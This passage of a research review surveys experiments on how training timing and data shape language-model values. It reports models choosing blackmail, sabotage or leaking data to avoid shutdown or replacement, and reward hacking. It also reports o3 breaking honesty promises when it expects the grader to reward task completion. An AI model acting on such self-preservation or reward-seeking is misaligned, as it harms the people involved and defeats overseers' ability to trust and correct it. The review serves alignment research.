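Tice and colleagues also trained models with the synthetic documents added only near the end of training. Some trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training. Others finished midtraining on ordinary data and then trained on the same 500 million tokens in a short extra stage, mixed half and half with other text. The models in the previous table had trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents.

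| Examples added | Base model | After post-training, "AI assistant" prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned, extra final stage | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
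| Misaligned, extra final stage | 74% | 48% | 43% |

With the system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, midtraining alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit of adding aligned examples throughout. Without a system prompt, it gave only about half. In both cases, the extra final stage did nearly as well as adding examples throughout, with a small fraction of the text.

Late examples changed the base models most, in both directions, but post-training then undid more of the change. Under the "AI assistant" prompt, the model trained on aligned examples in the final stage rose from 1% to 14% after post-training, while the model trained on them throughout rose only from 9% to 12%.

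These results also weaken the suggestion that bad examples help. The models that received them late did not recover in post-training and ended up worse than the ordinary model. Perhaps 500 million tokens were too few to teach a model to recognise bad behaviour, or the examples came too late. The experiment changed the amount and the timing together, so it can't show which was responsible.

A developer can apply the late method to an existing base model and try several versions with little compute. Model spec midtraining, which adds documents explaining how a model should behave and why, also works at this point in training.

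### What a choice between two options can measure

The questions measure which option a model predicts an AI would choose, not what the model does when it has a task and the means to cheat. In the successor question, the misaligned option openly mentions misleading the evaluators. A model could learn that AIs in such questions pick the respectable answer, yet still hide a failed test when it writes code. A model that is honest only when it expects to be checked would also do well on these questions. Tice and colleagues note that their models are too small for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

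The held-out questions were similar to the main ones. Claude wrote both sets, in the same format and on related risks. Midtraining had also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Averaging over eight versions of each question, with the options in both orders, removes the effect of a preference for the letter A but doesn't make the situations more varied.

Other tests suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. The researchers rewrote old stories to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Training on about 880 million tokens of these stories reduced misaligned choices far less than training on the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from a river journey to a data centre. Marks and colleagues hope that stories about AIs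 at ease with being switched off will produce such an AI. This result casts some doubt on that hope, because the stories may have to resemble the situations that matter.

The aligned documents also hardly changed the models' scores on standard personality traits such as agreeableness. They lowered scores on some darker traits, such as a tendency to manipulate people, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. Tice and colleagues therefore changed how a model expects an AI to act in certain high-stakes situations, which is useful but less than giving it a good character.

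### When to begin

If early text forms instincts, developers should add safety data as soon as pretraining starts. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (January 2026), using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens of text. Their safety data included harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. In one version, they also put a special tag at random points in harmful documents, so that the model learned to expect it near harmful text.

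One model trained on this data from the start. Others trained on only safe text, either throughout or for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. The best time to introduce the data depended on how tokens are picked when the model generates text. With ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the base models that started on the data at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, which keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly drops the half that the tag is most likely to follow, introducing the data from the start was usually best.

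Sam and colleagues guess that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and longer training strengthens that link. But this doesn't fully explain what happened when they attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to defeat their safeguards. The models that started at 20% or 60% held up better even with SafeBeam, and timing made little difference with ordinary decoding.

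The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary decoding. This supports the worry that a model trained without examples of scams may fail to recognise one. Models given safety data earlier in training also got more of it, which could have confounded the comparison, but the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest.

The researchers also trained each model further on school mathematics problems. Starting after about 20% of pretraining left the models safest under ordinary decoding, and the differences between starting points were clearest after this further training. The experiment comes close to showing how long honesty lasts, but it measured how often a model goes along with harmful requests, and a model that refuses all of them can still lie.

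### The same values, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a better-controlled test of timing. The researchers added first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment discussed its document in light of a written constitution. The researchers trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in midtraining, so both learned from the same text. They then gave both models the same post-training.

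Early comments had a much larger effect on values. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added text, the larger early model, with 3 billion weights, chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. For a smaller model with less pretraining, the difference was about 4 points. The larger early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late and ordinary models favoured learning and creativity. But midtraining worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

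This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that late examples work nearly as well. One possible reason is that their documents closely resembled their questions. A model may be able to learn the right answer for a familiar kind of situation late in training, but need longer exposure to apply a value in situations its examples didn't cover. This is a guess, and the experiments also differ in other ways, including the size of the models and the style of the added text.

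The early values also lasted better. After post-training, the researchers trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's values weakened, but the early models kept their lead. Refusals were much more fragile. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the share back to about 2%. When the researchers blocked an internal pattern that refusals depend on, refusals broke down, but the early models kept their lead on values.

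In another test, the researchers removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while the ordinary model never did, so the early model must have learned to cite it in pretraining. However, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training answers matched the style of the comments, so a developer could put good values into pretraining and then fail to bring them out in post-training.

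### Whether models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are elastic, meaning that they resist being moved away from their pretrained behaviour and return to it when further training disturbs them.

They compare the pretraining and post-training data to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory a dataset's size plays the part of stiffness, so that

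$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 = |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the two datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are how far a disturbance moves the model from each. SmolLM3 read about 300 times as many tokens before post-training as during it. By this rule, a little further training would move it about 300 times as far from its post-training data as from its earlier text.

The mathematics assumes that the model learns from all the data as one mixture. But developers train in stages, and the order makes a large difference, as the late examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment show. The amount of data alone therefore can't determine which behaviour the model ends up with.

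Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving a model at three points during fine-tuning and collecting the answers it gave at each. They then trained later versions on earlier answers, and earlier versions on later answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that it is easier to return a model to an earlier state than to move it to a later one. But a later version has already been through the training that produced the earlier answers, so it might predict them well even if it has no tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior.

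Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on far fewer unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models trained on more safe or positive examples lost that behaviour faster and then levelled off. The one-weight calculation explains some of this, because a weight further from its target moves faster. But it can't explain why the models with the most safe or positive training ended up less safe or positive than the others. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which would be bad news for developers if it continued at the scale of today's best models.

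Two papers from 2026 take up the idea. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues use it to explain why harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe. They calculated how strongly each of 15,000 harmless examples would change a model's weights, then trained on different selections of 3,000. In one Qwen model, training on the examples with the strongest effect raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on those with a moderate effect raised it to 5.8%. Training on the strongest examples also left the model closer to its pretrained behaviour.

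These examples mostly had very short answers, where the tuned model would have written at length. So the model may have been losing its chatty style, along with its refusals. If elasticity were the main cause, the strongest examples should push the weights back towards their pretrained values. They did so slightly more than other examples in the last layers, but no more in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues accept that the evidence for this part is preliminary, and their method of leaving out the strongest examples works whether or not elasticity is the reason.

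Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. They found that rebound works in both directions. A model that has learned to misbehave returns to normal after a few steps of harmless training, just as a safe model quickly becomes unsafe. In the simplest version of their theory, the force behind the rebound is

$$-S\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i q_i^2$$

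where $S$ is the probability that the model answers safely, $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token in a safe answer, and $q_i$ is the same for an unsafe one. The sums are largest when the model always says the same thing. Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers begin in ten equally likely ways. If its safe answers always begin with the same word, the force is −0.89. If they too begin in ten equally likely ways, it is only −0.08.

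This formula depends on how one-sided and repetitive the model's present behaviour is, which a developer can change. It doesn't include the size of the pretraining data. In the paper's experiments, models that learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster during later training than models that learned from varied answers, even when that training had nothing to do with safety. The forces themselves couldn't be measured in a large model, so the experiments show only that it behaves as the theory predicts.

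They also found that earlier training leaves a trace that elasticity doesn't explain. They trained models to be safe, reversed that training until the models were about as unsafe as before, and then taught them safety again. The longer the original safety training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. The same happened with misbehaviour, and models that seemed cured relapsed within a few steps of bad training. A developer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an old disposition has gone. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should align models with varied examples.

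Pretraining may also affect how far a bad lesson spreads, like the one that models learned from insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied something similar in a small artificial world with two conflicting versions of its rules. Researchers taught models to follow one version, then trained them on the other in a narrow task. When pretraining had contained more of the unwanted version, the change spread further. Its size in other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its size in the trained task. For real language models, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how aligned its answers will be afterwards, but that the fine-tuning data matter too. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents did not protect against this kind of spread.

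### Instincts or lessons

The fostered goats showed that learned dispositions can last, as instincts do, so the persistence of these effects fits both the evolution view and the lifetime view of pretraining. A better test is whether later experience can produce the same disposition in a model or animal that didn't have it. Tice and colleagues' extra final stage of training did this with less than a thousandth of the training text, at least for answers to two-choice questions. Hand-raised wolf puppies, by contrast, stayed much warier of strangers than dogs did.

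The readiness that Itzhak and colleagues found looks more like an instinct, since the same fine-tuning data brought out opposite biases in different base models. The advantage of early values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* could reflect a sensitive period, but sensitive periods are a feature of lifetime learning, so this wouldn't favour the evolution view.

Refusals are least like instincts, because developers can add them late and training on 60,000 chemistry examples can undo many of them. The broader values in the same models came from early text and survived better, so a developer who checks only whether a model still refuses harmful requests may learn very little about whether it is still honest. To find out when honesty has to be taught, researchers would need to train several models on equal amounts of the same text about honesty, some early and others late, and then compare how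 they behave in long tasks where lying would help them.

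## How later training changes the dispositions a model starts with

Itzhak and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning data could bring out opposite biases in two base models, a difference nobody had planned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of difference on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on text about a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples.

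### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They attributed the preferences to affordability in one spec and to a liking for American things in the other. They generated documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of a Llama base model with 8 billion weights on each set. They then fine-tuned both models identically on conversations in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

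The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models given the midtraining but not trained on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

Bayes' rule explains why the earlier text could matter so much. Let $A$ be the explanation that the assistant values affordability, $B$ the explanation that it values American things, and $D$ the cheese conversations. Then

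$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The conversations fit both explanations about equally well, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and the odds between $A$ and $B$ barely change from what they were after midtraining. But the conversations do raise the probability of both explanations relative to the alternatives. Suppose midtraining gives $A$ a probability of 10% and $B$ 1%, and the conversations are 100 times as likely under either of them as under anything else. $A$ then rises to 84% and $B$ to 8%. If both had started at 1%, they would have ended up equally likely, at about 34% each.

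The midtraining text therefore acts like a prior for later learning, and it has more influence when the fine-tuning examples are ambiguous. If the conversations had included a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one, the model could have learned from the fine-tuning data alone whether the preferences were based on price or country of origin.

### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

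For this they wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a conversation with one question and one answer. The comparison method used similar conversations but also trained the model on written-out reasoning.

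| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After fine-tuning with written reasoning | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining and fine-tuning together worked far better than either did alone. Although the models had learned from short conversations, they also behaved better in long tasks with tools, where the threat was hidden among emails. But the subject was less new to them than the setting, because the midtraining documents had discussed the motives the test provokes.

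More fine-tuning reduced midtraining's advantage. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same performance. But with the most data, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. This is expected, since a prior should lose influence as evidence accumulates. However, because both methods scored close to zero, the test can't show whether one would do better in a harder situation. The comparison also used only one random seed.

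They also compared three versions of a spec. One had only five rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third added more detailed rules instead. The two longer versions were about the same length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

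### Practice tests and advice to users

Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the models had tools and faced a dramatic situation, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect from an AI in a story. The researchers also considered whether post-training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether training in other skills had caused bad side effects.

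Part of the evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the character called Claude more than to AIs in general. The persona selection model would also predict this.

They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

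| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data were the least like the test, since the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from test-like situations, and the resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on test-like situations had improved results on the test but not on the audit. Anthropic saw the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very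 different from those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misaligned share rose to 19%. A model that trains only on good choices may learn to recognise the test, but good explanations may teach it principles it can use elsewhere.

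Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail, but they narrated the character's reasoning as well as its actions. Tice and colleagues found a much smaller effect from training on rewritten classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The narrated reasoning may explain the difference, although Kutasov's Claude models were probably also much larger.

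### Whether the gains last

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would undo these gains. They trained three versions of a small Claude model on the constitution documents and a fourth without them, then put all four through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and behaviour continued to improve during the reinforcement learning.

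This is a fairly easy test, because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Reinforcement learning for coding might reward a model for cheating on a test suite, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop the model from learning to cheat.

Other researchers put constitutional text into the midtraining of a model with 120 billion weights. Versions with the text blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a version without it. Supervised fine-tuning made every version blackmail more, but the gap hardly changed, either then or after further training on school mathematics. Some other advantages vanished after fine-tuning, including on tests that put the model under pressure over two turns or made its values conflict. The experiment didn't include a version that received the same text during fine-tuning, so it can't show whether midtraining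 is the best time to add it.

Anthropic's researchers consider the problem unsolved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The practice situations in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment are a clear example of this narrow effect. Their advice data show that wider effects are possible, but the researchers measured those effects with a limited set of tests and accept that Claude might still act harmfully in situations the tests don't cover.

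### Narrow training with wide effects

Bad behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to many others, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards became misaligned more broadly.

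So a short late stage of training can change how a model behaves almost everywhere without necessarily erasing what was there before. Huang and colleagues' misbehaving models recovered quickly and relapsed just as quickly, so a new disposition can be broad but easy to remove and restore. A developer therefore has to measure a disposition's breadth and persistence separately.

It is also unclear whether narrow training creates the bad disposition or selects a character the model learned in pretraining, which would fit the persona selection model. Either way, a developer who checked only the base model would not have predicted the problem.

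### Traits that reward carries along

Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes under selection. For a trait that we can score from an answer alone, it is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the model's answers, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to show the trait more strongly.

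Suppose a model gets half its sums right, and flatters the user in 40% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It then flatters the user 30% of the time overall. If training raises its share of right answers to 60%, it flatters the user 32% of the time, even though the grader checked only the arithmetic.

Soubki and colleagues tested a similar case with a very small Qwen model, with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice sums after seeing another person's suggested answer, and was rewarded only for being right. The suggestions were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on new questions. Models whose suggestions had been right 25% of the time or less did not, and neither did models trained without suggestions.

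With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so the models had learned to rely on suggestions only where they were informative. This is sensible for a model that is bad at arithmetic. A stronger model might have less to gain from suggestions and so become less deferential. But the experiment shows how a correct reward can produce a bad habit, just as an inborn taste for sugar could.

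Soubki and colleagues compare such traits to the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes, though the ears are a poor example, given Lord and colleagues' figures. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled how closely the trait correlated with the reward.

The Price equation accounts for the change from one step to the next but doesn't predict a whole training run. It implies that selection can't increase a trait that never appears. *Echo Chamber*, by Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), likewise concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining. In a language model, though, almost any behaviour has some small probability, so the practical question is how long training takes to make a rare behaviour common.

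### How long a rare behaviour takes to spread

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), how often a model shows a behaviour just before reinforcement learning helps to predict how often it will show it afterwards, but the frequency can change dramatically. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward gives a better prediction. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour and $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ is its log-odds, then

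$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $g$ is how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, and $c$ depends on the training recipe. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ appears because a model can learn about a behaviour only from groups of answers in which some show it and others don't.

If $g$ stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% of answers takes about 8 times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. The research group Geodesic describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

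When two behaviours earn similar rewards, the base model's leanings can decide which one wins, because the more common behaviour is reinforced more often early in training. A short run may never bring out a rare behaviour, but a long run can make it dominant if it earns more reward. Lengthening the run therefore makes the final behaviour depend more on the reward and less on the model's initial leanings.

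Selection can continue after release. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer may give the next job to whichever copy of an agent completed the last one. It also describes automated test environments in which a scorer checks only whether an agent finished its task. In such an environment, honesty raises an agent's score only if it helps the agent finish the task.

### Pleasing the grader

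In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more "reward-seeking", meaning more inclined to act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks honest.

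Because good behaviour can come from either motive, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because a model might have recognised it as a test.

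Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 was more honest than the early version when it expected honesty to be rewarded. So the training had made o3's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to want, rather than simply making it less honest.

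The late version might also simply have been better at absorbing any invented document. Højmark and colleagues checked this with 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, but its choices changed comparatively little when the documents concerned conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved.

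They also measured a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that other people had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, even though the cheating had nothing to do with the invented preferences.

The effect may not appear in every model. In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This may be because Olmo 3, a smaller project than o3, had too little of this training, but that is only a guess. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

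### Why varied training might favour it

Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it can help in every environment that has a grader. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of practice in total, split evenly across environments. With ten environments, a habit that helps in only one gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement. With 500 environments, it gets two. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

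*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model in which reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies even if it starts out very unlikely, as long as the training is varied enough. The variety needed follows an approximate power law in the starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. It too predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

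This seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who made their safety training more varied by adding descriptions of unused tools and a wider range of instructions, and found that misbehaviour fell faster. But both results could occur because variety favours whatever disposition earns reward in every environment. In safety training, that disposition may be a concern for avoiding harm. When environments reward very different things and some have faulty graders, the main feature they share may be that reward depends on satisfying the grader's criteria.

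Training on more varied situations can't by itself distinguish an honest model from one that seeks reward, because a good grader gives both the same score. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that adding situations is enough to remove reward-seeking. Developers could try to build graders that reward the behavior developers want, and change a model's beliefs, as in the o3 experiment, to check what it has learned.

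### As reinforcement learning grows

Højmark and colleagues note that leading developers are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. Later training therefore probably does more to set a model's dispositions than it used to, though the effect varies between dispositions. In the equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a behaviour with no advantage under the reward ($g = 0$) stays at its starting level. An assistant's attitude to having many copies of itself might be an example, unless it happens to go with something that graders reward. A behaviour with a large advantage eventually becomes dominant from almost any starting point. Honesty about failed tests could easily be subject to this kind of pressure, since hiding a failure may raise a coding model's score.

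If pretraining plays the role of evolution, later stages should bring out what it supplied. Claude's fallback on stories about AI fits this well, as does Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. The change in o3 fits less well, because the model's honesty came to depend on the grader during a stage that supposedly only finishes what pretraining began. Karpathy did expect reinforcement learning to add a tendency to work out what earns reward, but he based this on his account of reinforcement learning, not on the comparison with evolution.

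If pretraining is lifetime learning, late training should be able to change a great deal, and the reward should matter. The o3 results and the success of heavy fine-tuning both fit this view. So does the cheese experiment, because people's upbringing affects what they take from later lessons. But the view would have been just as compatible with midtraining whose effects faded as soon as fine-tuning began, so these results give it only modest support.

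Amodei's intermediate view predicts more specifically that reinforcement learning will generalise as its tasks become more varied. If the toy models are right, it will also generalise in ways developers don't want. The related idea that training selects a character predicted the wide effects of narrow training better than either biological comparison did. It is less useful for explaining why a model would become steadily more sensitive to its grader, though the model might have learned a suitable character from text about students and examiners.

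The experiments so far leave out an important combination of good explanations and later training that rewards only capability. Kutasov and colleagues gave models good explanations and then rewarded them for being harmless, while Højmark and colleagues studied rewards for capability without any safety training. A developer could give one of two copies of a base model constitutional midtraining, then put both through the same long run of coding tasks with imperfect graders. If the midtrained copy still kept its promises when it believed it would gain by breaking them, midtraining would have instilled a disposition that heavy reinforcement learning didn't easily change.
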